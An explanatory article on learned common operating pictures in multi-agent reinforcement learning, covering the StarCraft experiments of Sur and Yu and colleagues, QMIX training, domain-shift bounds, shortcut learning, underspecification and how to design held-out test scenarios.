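# Testing learned common operating pictures and policies on held-out scenarios

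## What is a learned common operating picture, and how does it work?

A common operating picture (COP), also called a common operational picture, is one shared account of the positions and condition of all relevant units in an operation. Military staffs use it to plan and to coordinate movements, and emergency services use it to manage disaster response. The glossary of the Joint Chiefs of Staff's *Common Tactical Picture Reporting Requirements* (2012) defines it as "a single identical display of relevant information shared by more than one command". Militerm's *COP*, an entry in an Estonian database of defence terms, also gives a looser definition, in which each user's picture is tailored to their needs as long as the underlying data are shared.

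A civilian common operating picture covers more than positions. JESIP's *Common operating picture*, guidance for the British emergency services, calls for an overview of what has happened, what it might imply and what might happen next. The overview can be a written situation report or a live dashboard. In the United States, FEMA's *Communications and Information Management* describes incident response as relying on systems that give this picture to every command and coordination site.

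People do much of the work of keeping a common operating picture (COP) current. Under a Joint Chiefs of Staff instruction, the air, land, maritime and special operations commands each maintain their own picture and send it to a joint headquarters, where a data cell merges them and passes the result up to the COP for the whole theatre. The entries are either tracks (one aircraft, ship, missile or emitter) or units (a body of troops with its vehicles and weapons). The instruction warns that manual input may overburden the reporting cells. To deal with stale entries, a sample order sets a three-minute update interval and a one-hour deletion limit for air tracks, compared with 15 minutes and 24 hours for surface tracks.

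A learned picture is a COP that a trained neural network produces from partial observations and messages. *Data-Driven Distributed Common Operational Picture from Heterogenous Platforms using Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (Sur, Raghavan and colleagues, 2024) describes one in detail. The researchers, from the research institute SRI and the US Army Research Laboratory, say the manual process is too slow for swarms of unmanned platforms. They define the picture narrowly as the current position, health, shield, weapon status and type of each unit on both sides, excluding implications and intentions.

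Ordinary software can also merge reports, using a fixed rule. In the simulator of *UC-PSRO* (2026), a study of adversarial swarms, each friendly agent gets the state of every teammate it can reach over the communication links, through any number of hops, plus every enemy that it or one of those teammates senses. The resulting picture omits enemies that none of them senses, but it contains no invented ones. A learned network instead outputs a position and a health value for every unit at every step, including enemies beyond everybody's view, based on regularities in its training data. Sur and colleagues count it as an advantage that nobody has to write down a model of sensor noise or enemy movement. However, the accuracy of the network's estimate for an unseen unit depends on how closely the present battle resembles the ones in training.

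### Scenarios, episodes and policies

Sur and colleagues train and test in the real-time strategy game StarCraft II, using the StarCraft Multi-Agent Challenge (SMAC), a research interface that controls each unit separately. A scenario consists of a map, both sides' forces, their starting positions (the laydown), their capabilities and a win condition. In the Withdrawing Attack scenario, three friendly units face five enemies, can retreat faster than the enemies can follow, and win if they kill all five before a timer runs out. An episode is one simulated run from start to finish. The win rate is the share of episodes that the friendly side wins, which Sur and colleagues calculate over 5,000 episodes.

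Each friendly unit is an agent. It observes part of the map, receives messages, and then either moves in one of the four compass directions or attacks an enemy within range. The policy is the learned rule that chooses this action based on the agent's observations and messages, and all agents run copies of the same policy. The enemy follows fixed behaviour rules. Only the simulator has the ground truth, the actual state of all units.

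A held-out test scenario is one that the developers did not use to train the system or to choose between versions of it. The second condition is easy to break by accident. A developer who trains five versions and keeps the one with the best test score has used the test scenarios to choose a version, so those scenarios are no longer held out.

Robustness is how much performance a system keeps under conditions that were not in its training. Resilience, in systems engineering, is the ability to absorb, adapt to and recover from a disruption during a mission. Sur and colleagues use the word "resilience" but measure robustness, because they compare win rates before and after a change of conditions and do not track recovery within an episode.

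### The formal model

The standard model for such problems is the decentralized partially observable Markov decision process (Dec-POMDP). It is partially observable because each agent sees only part of the state, decentralized because each agent chooses its own action, and Markov because the next state depends only on the present state and the actions taken in it. In the notation of Sur and colleagues, lightly simplified, it is a tuple

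$$M = (N, P_0, \mathcal{S}, \{\mathcal{O}^i\}, \{\mathcal{A}^i\}, \mathcal{T}, \mathcal{R}, \{p^i\})$$

where

- $N$ is the number of agents and $\mathcal{S}$ the set of possible states;
- $P_0$ is the probability distribution over laydowns;
- $p^i$ stands for the capabilities of agent $i$, such as its sight range;
- $\mathcal{O}^i$ is the function that turns a state and those capabilities into what the agent observes;
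- $\mathcal{A}^i$ is the set of actions open to it;
- $\mathcal{T}$ gives the next state, and $\mathcal{R}$ a reward between −1 and +1 that the whole team shares.

An episode begins with a draw of $s_0$ from $P_0$. At each step $t$, agent $i$ receives $o_t^i = \mathcal{O}^i(s_t, p^i)$ and picks $a_t^i$, the simulator computes $s_{t+1} = \mathcal{T}(s_t, a_t^1, \dots, a_t^N)$, and the team collects $r_t$. Training looks for a policy $\pi$ with a high expected total reward,

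$$J(\pi; M) = \mathbb{E}_{s_0 \sim P_0}\left[\sum_t \gamma^t r_t\right].$$

The discount factor $\gamma$ is 0.99 in these experiments, so a reward 100 steps away counts for about 37% of an immediate one. *Enhancing Multi-Agent Coordination through Common Operating Picture Integration* (Yu, Lee and colleagues, 2023), an earlier paper in the same line of work, adds messages to the tuple. Agent $i$ receives messages from agent $j$ only if the distance between them is below a communication range $\rho$.

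A test scenario is then simply a second process,

$$M' = (N, P_0', \mathcal{S}, \{\mathcal{O}^i\}, \{\mathcal{A}^i\}, \mathcal{T}, \mathcal{R}, \{p'^i\}),$$

and the quantity of interest is how well a policy trained only on $M$ does on $M'$. Moving the area where the friendly force starts changes $P_0$. Cutting the sight range from 30 pixels to 20 changes $p^i$. Sur and colleagues vary these two entries and leave the other six alone. The enemy's behaviour, which the formalism counts as part of $\mathcal{T}$, therefore stays the same in every test, so a high score on $M'$ is no evidence about an opponent with different tactics.

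*Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026), a survey, describes the usual arrangement, which is called centralized training with decentralized execution. The algorithm may use the global state and every agent's actions during training, but in use each agent has only its own observations, its memory and possibly limited communication. Ground truth can therefore serve as a training target for agents that will never have access to it.

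### One tank, two observers

Observations in the simulator are egocentric. An agent observes another unit's distance and direction from its own position, so a teammate elsewhere cannot use those numbers directly.

Take coordinates in metres, with x pointing east and y pointing north. Agent A, at (0, 0), observes a tank 1,200 m away, 30 degrees north of east. The tank is at (1200 cos 30°, 1200 sin 30°), or about (1039, 600). Agent B is at (2000, 0). If B adopted A's report unchanged, it would look for the tank 1,039 m to its east, when the tank is in fact to its west. B has to subtract its own position, which gives (−961, 600). In general

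$$r_B = r_A + x_A - x_B,$$

where $r$ is the tank's position relative to each agent and $x$ is the agent's own position on the map.

Any error in B's own position shifts its estimate of the tank's position by the same amount. If B's navigation is off by 150 m and B takes itself to be at (2150, 0), it places the tank at (−1111, 600), also 150 m off. An error in A's position has the same effect. If GPS is denied altogether, B cannot work out the difference $x_A - x_B$ unless it can observe A directly or both can observe and recognise some third unit. Yu and colleagues illustrate the case where neither is possible with an example in which two agents observe each other, a third is beyond visual range, and several different pictures fit everything the agents have seen.

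Sur and colleagues handle this by training each agent's network to output a picture centred on that agent. The agent can then use the picture without knowing its own map coordinates, but the network has to learn from examples how to convert between reference frames. The observation includes two extra numbers for GPS, which the simulator sets to zero when it jams the signal.

### From observations to a picture

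For each unit in view, the observation vector lists distance, relative coordinates, health, shield and type, and whether the unit is within firing range. The observing agent's own health, shield and type follow. The vector has a fixed length, with zeros in place of units that are dead or outside the field of view.

An encoder network compresses the current observation and the agent's previous action into a short vector,

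$$z_t^i = E_{obs}(o_t^i, a_{t-1}^i),$$

with every entry between −1 and +1. A matching decoder can reconstruct the observation and the action from $z$. This pairing is an autoencoder, and the reconstruction requirement keeps the encoder from discarding what the agent saw. (The explicit decoder is optional; in a second variant the observation comes out of the full picture instead, by cutting out the part within the agent's field of view.)

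Each agent then broadcasts a pair of vectors, $[z, z_s]$. The first encodes what the agent observes, and the second encodes its local picture of the rest of the battlefield, which it builds by merging the messages it has received. Agents that are out of range of each other need others to relay their information, and merging avoids forwarding every message, which can make traffic grow exponentially. Messages arrive one step later. If jamming or distance blocks a message, the receiver gets zeros and the sender cannot tell that it was lost.

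Sur and colleagues also say these vectors are secure because an adversary cannot easily interpret them. This protection looks weak, since all agents carry the same network weights and a single captured machine therefore contains the decoder.

The merging step uses cross-attention, a method for weighting the items of one list by their relevance to the items of another. Let $c = [z^1, \dots, z^N]$ be the observation vectors received and $c^s = [z_s^1, \dots, z_s^N]$ the picture vectors. With learned matrices $W_q$, $W_k$ and $W_v$,

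$$z_s^i \propto \mathrm{softmax}(QK^T)V, \qquad Q = W_q c,\quad K = W_k c^s,\quad V = W_v c^s.$$

The product $QK^T$ scores how well each observation vector matches each picture vector. The softmax turns these scores into positive weights that sum to one, and the output is a weighted average. For example, scores of 2, 0 and 0 give weights of about 0.79, 0.11 and 0.11. Training sets the matrices and so determines which messages count in which situation.

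The agents can repeat the exchange several times within one simulation step. Going from one round to three raised the win rate from 0.33 to 0.97 in Air-Ground Recon, where one aerial unit has to guide ten ground units to a single enemy. In TigerClaw, an armoured battle that Army experts designed around terrain with four viable crossing points, the win rate barely changed (0.85 to 0.87), and in Withdrawing Attack it fell from 0.98 to 0.93. So the extra rounds seem to help mostly when one unit has information that the others need.

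The sequence of $z_s$ values then feeds a gated recurrent unit (GRU), a network that carries a hidden state from step to step. This state, a vector $h_s$ of 64 numbers, serves as memory, so an enemy who has left everybody's view can remain in the picture. If the starting positions are available, a linear layer writes them into this memory before the first step, $h_0 = W_{init}\,s_0$. This makes the task much easier, because the network only has to track movements from a given start instead of also finding the enemy. Sur and colleagues treat this input as optional, whereas Yu and colleagues assume it throughout. The simulator provides $s_0$ exactly, but in the field it would come from reconnaissance.

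Finally, a decoder, $D_{cop}$, turns $h_s$ into the picture, which gives the relative position and attributes of every unit. It is trained to reproduce the ground truth, centred on the agent in question.

The result is $N$ pictures, one per agent, which are "common" only in the looser of the two military senses. To display them to a human, Sur and colleagues average the predicted positions of each unit and draw an ellipse around it, sized by the standard deviation across agents. They read a small ellipse as low uncertainty and high consensus, but it measures only consensus, since copies of one network that receive much the same messages can all place a tank in the same wrong spot.

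The decoder's training creates a related difficulty. Sur and colleagues want the picture to work as a density over the battlefield, but the decoder outputs one value per attribute, and training penalises that value's distance from the truth. Suppose a tank is equally likely to be at either of two crossings 1,000 m apart. The midpoint minimises the expected squared error, at 250,000 m² compared with 500,000 m² for picking one crossing, even though there may be no crossing there. In *GlobeDiff*, Yang, Yang and colleagues (2026) make this objection to single-estimate methods in general. They instead use a diffusion model, which starts from random noise and uses the observations to refine it step by step into one plausible global state. Different noise can produce a different plausible state. However, each agent still acts on a single sample, and the error bound they prove for ambiguous cases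 guarantees only that the sample is close to some plausible state, not necessarily the true one. *MA-JEPA* (2026) uses no shared picture when the agents are deployed. Each agent acts from its own latent state, and a joint predictor connects the agents only during training.

### Choosing actions

The policy has a second GRU, which summarises the agent's own observations and actions in a vector $h_\pi$. Linear layers take the combined vector $[h_s, h_\pi]$ and output a Q-value for each action, which estimates the total reward if the agent takes that action and then follows the policy. Except when exploring during training, the agent takes the action with the highest Q-value. The policy uses $h_s$, the memory from which the picture is decoded, and never receives the decoded picture that a human operator would see, so either can contain an error that the other does not.

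Since the reward belongs to the whole team, training has to work out what each agent contributed. Sur and colleagues use an existing algorithm for this, from *QMIX* (2018). It combines the agents' Q-values into one team value, in the simplest version by a weighted sum,

$$Q^{mix}(s, a^1, \dots, a^N) = \sum_{i=1}^N \theta_i(s)\, Q(o^i, a^i),$$

where a further network computes the weights $\theta_i$ from the global state. That network and the mixing step exist only during training.

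The weights must not be negative. Sur and colleagues leave this condition out of their summary, but *Weighted QMIX* (2020) states it as $\partial Q^{mix}/\partial Q_i \ge 0$. Say agent 1 values attacking at 5 and retreating at 3, agent 2 values the same actions at 2 and 4, and the weights are 0.5 and 2. The best joint choice is for agent 1 to attack and agent 2 to retreat, worth 0.5 × 5 + 2 × 4 = 10.5, and each agent finds its part by picking the action it values most. If agent 1's weight were negative, the action it values most would be the wrong one for the team. *Monotonic Value Function Factorisation for Deep Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2020), the longer account of QMIX, adds that the state can raise or lower the weights without a similar restriction, so an agent's contribution can matter a lot in one situation and little in another. Not every problem factors this way, as *An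 Initial Introduction to Cooperative Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2024) points out. An attack that pays off only if all the other agents attack in the same step is hard to factor, and Air-Ground Recon comes close to that case because all ten ground units have to attack the enemy to defeat it.

### The joint loss

Picture and policy train together, on a single sum:

$$
\begin{aligned}
\mathcal{L} ={}& \left(Q^{mix}_t - (r_t + Q^{mix}_{t+1})\right)^2 + \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^N \left\| s_t^i - D_{cop}(h_s) \right\|_2 \\
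&+ \left\| o_t^i - \hat{o}_t^i \right\|_2 + \left\| a_{t-1}^i - \hat{a}_{t-1}^i \right\|_2 + \lambda_h (1-H)(H - H_{cop})^2
\end{aligned}
$$

The first term is the temporal-difference error of QMIX. It measures the difference between the current team value and what it should equal, which is the reward just received plus the team value one step later. Sur and colleagues say that this is a simplification. *Weighted QMIX* gives the full version, which multiplies the later value by the discount $\gamma$, evaluates it at the best available joint action, and takes it from a copy of the network that is updated only periodically.

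The second term is the picture error, the distance between each agent's decoded picture and the ground truth centred on that agent. The third and fourth are the autoencoder's reconstruction errors for the observation and the previous action.

The last term is the hallucination penalty. In this literature a hallucination is a destroyed unit that the picture still shows as alive. $H$ is the unit's true health on a scale from 0 to 1, $H_{cop}$ is its health in the picture, and $\lambda_h$ is 3 by default. A dead unit shown at health 0.6 gives a penalty of 3 × 1 × 0.36 = 1.08. A unit at half health shown at 0.2 gives 3 × 0.5 × 0.09 = 0.135, and for a unit at full health the penalty is zero whatever the picture shows. Sur and colleagues added the penalty because dead units stayed in the picture for a few steps, and they report that it reduced hallucination markedly without lowering the win rate.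 The input may be part of the cause, because a dead unit and an unseen unit both leave zeros in the observation vector, so the network has to infer a death from the history and from messages. The penalty does not help with the opposite error, where a live unit is missing from the picture. Only the general picture error penalizes that omission. Both errors appear in one TigerClaw picture that Sur and colleagues reproduce, where two of the four enemy units shown are already dead and a live enemy is missing.

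All the terms except the penalty have equal weight, and improving one can worsen another. In Withdrawing Attack, the picture error was low but grew during training, which Sur and colleagues interpret as a tradeoff of some picture accuracy for a better policy. In the other two scenarios, where winning depends on locating the enemy, the error fell steadily.

### The comparison methods

Sur and colleagues compare their system, QMIX plus the learned picture, with six others:

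- QMIX: each agent acts on its own observations, without communication.
- QMIX with known initial state: the same, with $s_0$ as an additional input to every agent.
- QMIX with raw shared observations: each agent receives everybody's unprocessed observations and combines them by cross-attention.
- TarMAC, from *TarMAC* (2018): each message carries a signature, and a receiver gives most weight to messages whose signature matches its own query.
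- NDQ: agents learn messages that are informative about the choice of action and otherwise as compressed as possible, according to the summary in *Mis-spoke or mis-lead* (2021).
- MASIA: agents send raw observations, and a network condenses them into a vector from which it can reconstruct the global state.

The second of these baselines is stronger in the earlier experiments, where Yu and colleagues give it the true state at every step rather than only at the start, so results for the two versions are not interchangeable. They also say that their method, unlike prior work, assumes a known initial state. A lead over TarMAC, NDQ or MASIA can therefore come from the common operating picture, from knowing where the enemy started, or from both. Comparison with the QMIX baselines that have access to the state is a better way to tell which.

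## Why can a picture that is precise in training fail when the scenario changes?

Training lowers the average picture error over the states that occur in training episodes, $\mathbb{E}_{s \sim d}[e(s)]$, where $d$ is the distribution of those states and $e(s)$ is the error in state $s$. A state that never occurs under $d$ has no weight in this average, so the network can be badly wrong there without raising the average. Rare states have little weight. If the error in some state is 100 times the average, but the state comes up once in 10,000 steps, it adds only about 1% to the average. A new laydown can make these unseen or rare states common.

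### A bound on the error in a new scenario

Ben-David, Blitzer and colleagues (2010), in *A theory of learning from different domains*, prove a standard bound for this situation. They consider a classifier $h$ that answers yes or no. The source domain, where training takes place, consists of a distribution of inputs $D_S$ and a rule $f_S$ that gives the right answer for each input. The target domain has its own $D_T$ and $f_T$. Then the error in the target domain satisfies

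$$\varepsilon_T(h) \le \varepsilon_S(h) + d_1(D_S, D_T) + \min\left\{\mathbb{E}_{D_S}|f_S - f_T|,\ \mathbb{E}_{D_T}|f_S - f_T|\right\}.$$

The first term is the error in the source domain. The second, $d_1$, is twice the largest difference between the two distributions' probabilities for any one set of inputs, so it ranges from 0 to 2. The third is the disagreement between the two rules.

Suppose a classifier reports whether the enemy holds a crossing, and is wrong in 5% of training cases. In the test scenario, 70% of the inputs follow the training distribution and 30% are of a kind that never appeared in training. The same rule determines the right answer in training and in the test. Then $d_1$ is 0.6 and the bound on the test error is 0.65. With the same 5% training error, the actual test error could be as low as 3.5%, if the classifier is right on every new kind of input, or as high as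 33.5%, if it is wrong on all of them.

The bound therefore limits how large the error can be but does not predict it. *On Learning Invariant Representation for Domain Adaptation* (2019) describes small values for all terms of this kind as sufficient for the classifier to do well in the new domain. If the terms are large, the classifier may still do well, but the bound does not guarantee it.

Ben-David and colleagues also prove a version with a narrower measure of distance, which counts only those differences between the domains on which two classifiers from the same family could disagree:

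$$\varepsilon_T(h) \le \varepsilon_S(h) + \tfrac{1}{2} d_{\mathcal{H}\Delta\mathcal{H}}(D_S, D_T) + \lambda.$$

Here $\lambda$ is the lowest combined error that a single classifier can achieve on the two domains. Unlike $d_1$, the new distance can in principle be estimated from unlabeled samples, by training a second classifier to tell source inputs from target inputs. The estimate adds a term that shrinks with the number of samples but grows with the VC dimension, the largest number of inputs that the family can label in every possible way. For a VC dimension of 100,000 and a million samples from each domain, that term alone is about 6.8, although an error rate cannot exceed 1. For large networks, the bound therefore shows which quantities contribute to the error but doesn't give a useful numerical limit.

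$\lambda$ matters a great deal for a learned picture. Suppose the enemy always starts behind the northern crossing in training and behind the southern one in the test. Before contact the agents see nothing in either case, so the network gets identical inputs, but the right answers are opposite. Any network that is right in one scenario is wrong in the other, so $\lambda$ is 1 for these inputs. Giving the agents the initial state removes this ambiguity because the inputs then differ, but the test input now contains values that were absent from training.

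A picture consists of continuous quantities, but *A review of domain adaptation without target labels* (2019) notes that this kind of bound extends to bounded real-valued losses. *A survey on domain adaptation theory* (2020) finds a source error and a divergence term in the cornerstone results it covers. A more serious mismatch is that Ben-David and colleagues assume independent samples from two fixed distributions, whereas successive steps of a battle are not independent and the agents' own actions affect which states come next.

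### Shortcuts

A network can reach a low training error by learning where opponents usually start instead of how to infer where they are. Yu and colleagues' setup of Air-Ground Recon makes this possible. In training, the enemy and the friendly aerial unit start together in one of the map's four corners, and the ten ground units start at random places, so searching the corners is a workable plan. Agents trained with plain QMIX win 62.6% of training episodes, but this alone does not establish that they search corners.

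Yu and colleagues also trained QMIX with different sight ranges and concluded that a larger range improves results on unfamiliar starting positions. Their results support this on two of the three test laydowns, but not on the third, where the aerial unit starts in the middle of the map, far from the enemy. Widening the range from 10 to 20 raised the training win rate from 63.0% to 72.2% but cut the win rate on this laydown from 51.2% to 9.0%. At a range of 30, the two rates were 98.9% and 48.5%. The drop may have occurred because ground units with a wider view learn to head for the aerial unit, which is always next to the enemy in training. Yu and colleagues did not test this explanation. They also don't report how much these win rates varied across training runs, so chance may account for part of the drop.

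The StarCraft benchmark itself provides better evidence for shortcuts. *SMACv2* (Ellis, Cook and colleagues, 2022) trained policies that received only the agent's identity and the time step. Such policies are called open-loop because they play back a sequence of actions whatever the enemy does. If the starting state and the simulator's rules contain no randomness, some fixed sequence is optimal, so an open-loop policy's success indicates how little a map requires agents to observe.

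With MAPPO, another widely used multi-agent algorithm, open-loop policies did as well as normal ones on several maps. Ellis and colleagues then tried QMIX on the maps that MAPPO had not completely solved. At least one of the two algorithms found a good open-loop policy on all but four maps. Withdrawing Attack, which Sur and colleagues and Yu and colleagues both use, is not one of the four. Normal policies were still better overall, sometimes by a wide margin. And even where an open-loop policy can win, that does not prove that a normal policy ignores its observations.

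In a second experiment, Ellis and colleagues tried to predict the team values of trained QMIX networks with every feature of the state and observations hidden. They could do so from the time step alone with less than 10% error in all but two scenarios, so the trained values depended mostly on how far the episode had progressed. In SMACv2, their replacement benchmark with random teams and starting positions, the open-loop policy failed on every map. A wildfire coordinator that trains on fires with a single ignition point could learn the same kind of shortcut.

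In *Remembering the Markov Property in Cooperative MARL*, Tessera, Hinckeldey and colleagues (2025) looked for shortcuts that depend on teammates. They built a game in which four agents score by predicting one another's actions. Agents with a memory and a view of their neighbours' last actions scored 9.97. Agents without any observations scored 8.94 or 9.23, depending on the network. These agents had settled on a fixed routine, which made them predictable to one another. When the researchers replaced two of the four agents with partners that followed other rules, the scores of every type of agent, including those that could observe their partners' actions, fell to between 4.0 and 4.8.

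Tessera, Hinckeldey and colleagues (2026), in *Probing Dec-POMDP Reasoning in Cooperative MARL*, extended this to 37 scenarios from several benchmarks. Memory reliably improved performance in 16 of them, including all 12 StarCraft-style maps. This is evidence that those maps require more than reacting to what is in view. However, a network with memory can also count time steps, so the agents may still be following a learned routine.

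The same audit measured how much one agent's history helps predict a teammate's next action, beyond what the teammate's own history provides. This flow of private information appeared in 6 of 9 maps in the original style and 2 of 3 in the SMACv2 style, or 67% of each. Tessera and colleagues suggest that the redesign may not have increased it as intended, but three maps of the newer type are weak evidence. Ellis and colleagues had also tested a different property, using open-loop policies.

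### Zeros that mean something else

Sur and colleagues' simulator uses zeros to represent all of the following: a jammed GPS receiver, a lost message, a unit out of sight and a dead unit. A network can learn to tell these cases apart only if training contains them in enough different contexts.

When an agent trains with GPS throughout, its two GPS inputs always hold a real position. If jamming then sets them to zero, the network may treat the agent as if it stood at the position that zeros represent, perhaps the corner or centre of the map, depending on how the coordinates are scaled. In the earlier example, agent B stood at (2000, 0), with the tank 961 m to its west. If B's GPS inputs drop to zero and its network has learned to subtract its own position, B places the tank 1,039 m to its east, an error of 2,000 m. This is an inference from how the inputs work, since the published win rates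 do not measure what the networks compute from the zeros.

Sur and colleagues also trained policies without GPS, which helps to separate the effect of unfamiliar inputs from that of missing information. In Air-Ground Recon, policies trained with GPS won 97% of episodes with it and 68% after losing it entirely. Policies trained without GPS won 94%, so the remaining information was nearly sufficient, and most of the loss arose because the first policies had never practised without GPS. In Withdrawing Attack, the win rate fell from 93% to 70%, and training without GPS also gave 70%. The agents seem to have lost information that they needed in this scenario, or at least information that training without GPS could not replace.

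An extra input that marks GPS as valid or invalid would not solve the problem alone. If this marker is always zero during training, the weights attached to it receive no gradient, because a weight's gradient is proportional to its input. They stay at their random starting values unless another part of training changes them. When jamming makes the marker nonzero, these weights affect the network's output even though they were never fitted to data.

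Shortening the sight range changes what an empty entry means. In TigerClaw the agents train with a range of 30 pixels, so an empty entry for a live enemy means that it is more than 30 pixels away. If the range is cut to 20 pixels, the entry is also empty for an enemy at 25. A network that has learned the original meaning would tend to rule out distances between 20 and 30 pixels, which is where an approaching enemy would be. The picture would then be wrong about nearby enemies in particular, though this too is an inference.

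### Errors that compound

A wrong picture can lead to a wrong action, which can lead to a state that is further from anything in training. If the picture in Air-Ground Recon puts the enemy in the wrong corner, ten ground units gather there and find nothing. The next picture then starts from a memory that contains the mistake. Communication can reinforce the mistake, since an agent includes it in messages to teammates and may later receive it back from one of them.

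The best-known mathematical account comes from imitation learning, in which a learner copies an expert's actions. *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning* (2010) restates a result by Ross and Bagnell. If a learner errs with probability $\epsilon$ per step on the states the expert visits, it can make up to $T^2\epsilon$ mistakes over $T$ steps when it acts for itself. With $\epsilon = 0.001$ and $T = 100$, the bound is 10 mistakes. If errors did not affect later steps, the expected number would be $T\epsilon = 0.1$.

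*Toward the Fundamental Limits of Imitation Learning* (2020) gives an informal derivation. The probability that the first error comes at step $t$ is $\epsilon(1-\epsilon)^{t-1}$. In the worst case the learner is lost from then on and gets each of the remaining $T-t+1$ steps wrong, counting the first error itself. The expected number of mistakes is then

$$\sum_{t=1}^{T} (T-t+1)\,\epsilon\,(1-\epsilon)^{t-1}.$$

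For the numbers above, this is about 4.9. Only about one episode in ten contains any error, but those episodes lose half their length on average. The total cannot exceed $T$, so at $\epsilon = 0.001$ the bound is uninformative once an episode has 1,000 steps.

For reinforcement learning this is only an analogy. An imitation learner trains on the expert's states and never sees what happens after a mistake. A reinforcement learner acts during training, so it reaches the states that follow its own mistakes and can learn to recover from them. *A Reduction of Imitation Learning* makes the corresponding point about imitation, that the number of mistakes can grow nearly in proportion to $T$ when the learner trains on states it reaches itself. But a policy practises recovery only within the training scenario, and nothing in training ensures that it can also recover from the states that follow a mistake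 on a new laydown.

Yu and colleagues report that picture error on unfamiliar starts correlates closely with the win rate. The correlation is consistent with this account but doesn't confirm it, because an unfamiliar start could degrade the picture and the policy separately. Their QMIX baseline that receives the true state at every step has no picture error, yet its win rate in Air-Ground Recon still fell from 96.6% in training to 55.8% and 60.2% on the two harder laydowns, which suggests that the policy is part of the problem.

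### Underspecification

The failures described so far would be expected to recur each time the same set-up is trained. *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning* (D'Amour, Heller and colleagues, 2020) describes a different problem, in which a training procedure can return many different models that do equally well on new data from the training distribution. The paper calls such a procedure underspecified. Which model it returns can depend on arbitrary choices such as the random seed, the number that fixes the network's initial weights and the order of its training data.

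A small example has the same structure as Air-Ground Recon. Let $x_1$ be the enemy's reported position along one axis and $x_2$ the position where the aerial unit started. Consider the estimate

$$\hat{y} = w x_1 + (1-w) x_2.$$

If the enemy stays near its starting point, $x_1$ and $x_2$ are practically equal throughout training and every value of $w$ fits. In a test where the enemy is at 90 and the aerial unit started at 50, the error is $40(1-w)$. A network that uses the report ($w=1$) has an error of zero and one that uses the shortcut ($w=0$) has an error of 40, even though their training errors are the same.

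D'Amour and colleagues looked for this in computer vision, medical imaging, language processing and predictions from health records. They trained models that differed only in choices such as the seed, then gave them stress tests, which probe behaviour that the ordinary test set does not cover. In all four areas, they found that models with equivalent scores on the ordinary test set diverged on the stress tests. They did not study reinforcement learning, where the seed also affects which states the agents explore, giving runs another way to diverge.

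The results of Sur and colleagues show a related pattern, though across methods rather than seeds. In Withdrawing Attack, three of their methods had a training win rate of 1.0, so the training scores could not be used to rank them. On the first changed laydown, the win rate was 0.87 for plain QMIX, 0.78 for QMIX with the learned picture, and 0.11 for QMIX with the known initial state. Averaging over 5,000 episodes brings the standard error of each figure below one percentage point, but only for the networks that were tested. A network trained from another seed could score quite differently.

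### Would broader training or larger models solve this?

Much of the above suggests varying the training scenarios until the test scenario is no longer new. Random starting positions made open-loop policies fail in SMACv2, and training without GPS recovered most of the lost win rate in Air-Ground Recon. The 2025 study by Tessera and colleagues gives the most direct support. They trained new agents with partners whose action cycles began at a random point in each episode, so no fixed routine could work. The same kind of network with memory that had previously settled on a routine now learned to identify the cycle from its observations. Tessera and colleagues conclude that the problem is the design of the tasks, not the capacity of the networks.

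This is a good argument against treating brittleness as a permanent property of neural networks, but it is weaker evidence of how a policy will do on any particular test. SMACv2 draws its training and test episodes from the same distribution, so a high score there only shows that a policy can handle new combinations of familiar elements. Variation also makes the task harder. QMIX and MAPPO, which come close to perfect scores on the original benchmark, won only about half the time on SMACv2's symmetric maps and very rarely when 20 units faced 23. In Withdrawing Attack, training without GPS did not recover anything.

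The common operating picture experiments barely test whether larger models would cope better with changed scenarios. The closest evidence comes from Yu and colleagues, who tested longer messages in Air-Ground Recon. Going from 4 numbers to 32 left the training win rate at 98% to 99% and raised the rate on the two harder laydowns from about 63% to about 70%, though some of the increases in between lowered it. The gain is modest, and message length is not the same as network size. More capacity could help a network learn a better rule from varied data. But when several rules fit the training data equally well, more capacity won't lead the network to the right one unless something else in the training favours it. More capacity also can't help in the case of the two crossings, where the inputs are identical but the right answers differ.

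## How are separate test scenarios designed?

How far a test scenario departs from training determines what one can conclude from a bad score. A fresh-episode test runs new episodes of the training scenario, with new draws from the same $P_0$ in the formal model. A single-change test alters only one factor, such as the sight range, and so changes one entry of $M$. A new-scenario test replaces the map, the forces or the win condition, usually along with several other things, and so changes several entries of $M$.

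Testing on fresh episodes can show that a policy has memorised particular episodes, but only if the episodes differ. Ellis and colleagues point out that episodes on the original StarCraft maps hardly differ, because the starting positions and unit types are constant. The training win rates in the COP papers come from tests on fresh episodes. A policy also needs a reasonable score on these tests before harsher ones can be informative. MASIA won none of its training episodes in Withdrawing Attack, so its failure on changed laydowns tells us nothing about its robustness.

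A single-change test can identify the cause of a failure. If the tester cuts only the sight range and the win rate falls by more than chance would explain, the cut caused the fall. A new-scenario test changes several things at once, such as the valley, the enemy and the quality of the radio links, which may be worse. Because this is closer to actual use, success is stronger evidence than success on a single change, but a failure doesn't show which change caused it.

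### What testers can vary

| Factor | A way to change it | What else changes |
|---|---|---|
| Laydown | Move one side's starting area | How hard the battle is for any policy |
| Sight range | Cut it from 9 pixels to 6 | The meaning of an empty entry |
| GPS | Set the position inputs to zero | Inputs take values absent from training |
| Communications | Drop or delay messages | The age of the information in the picture |
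| Opponent behaviour | Use another script or a trained team | Which states the battle passes through |
| Teammates | Add agents that trained separately | Whether agents can read each other's messages |
| Terrain | Move the crossings | Routes and travel times |
| Force size | Add or remove units | The balance of strength |

Because of these side effects, a lower score may mean either that the policy is brittle or just that the new condition is harder. A retrained ceiling, which is the score of the same method after training in the test condition, helps to separate the two explanations. If the retrained policy also does badly, the condition is hard or lacks information that the agents need.

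For some of these factors, the system's design largely determines the result in advance. The observations in Sur and colleagues' simulator contain no geographical features, so in TigerClaw the network has to learn from experience where the four crossings are. On another map, its input would not show that the crossings had moved. The fixed-length input vectors also have no room for a larger force. A teammate trained separately would send encoded vectors that the others had never learned to interpret.

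Changing one factor at a time has a cost, because it misses combined effects. Let $y_{00}$ be the win rate in the training condition, $y_{10}$ the rate with a shorter sight range, $y_{01}$ the rate with lost messages, and $y_{11}$ the rate with both. The interaction is

$$I = y_{11} - y_{10} - y_{01} + y_{00}.$$

Suppose the first three rates are 0.95, 0.90 and 0.90. If the two losses added up, the last would be 0.85. But agents with a short sight range depend more on messages, so the measured rate might be 0.45, which gives an interaction of −0.40. Neither single-change test would have shown this. Real operations tend to degrade in several ways at once, so tests that change several factors approximate them better. But testing every combination soon becomes impractical. Eight factors at two levels each give 256 combinations, compared with nine conditions for the baseline and the single changes.

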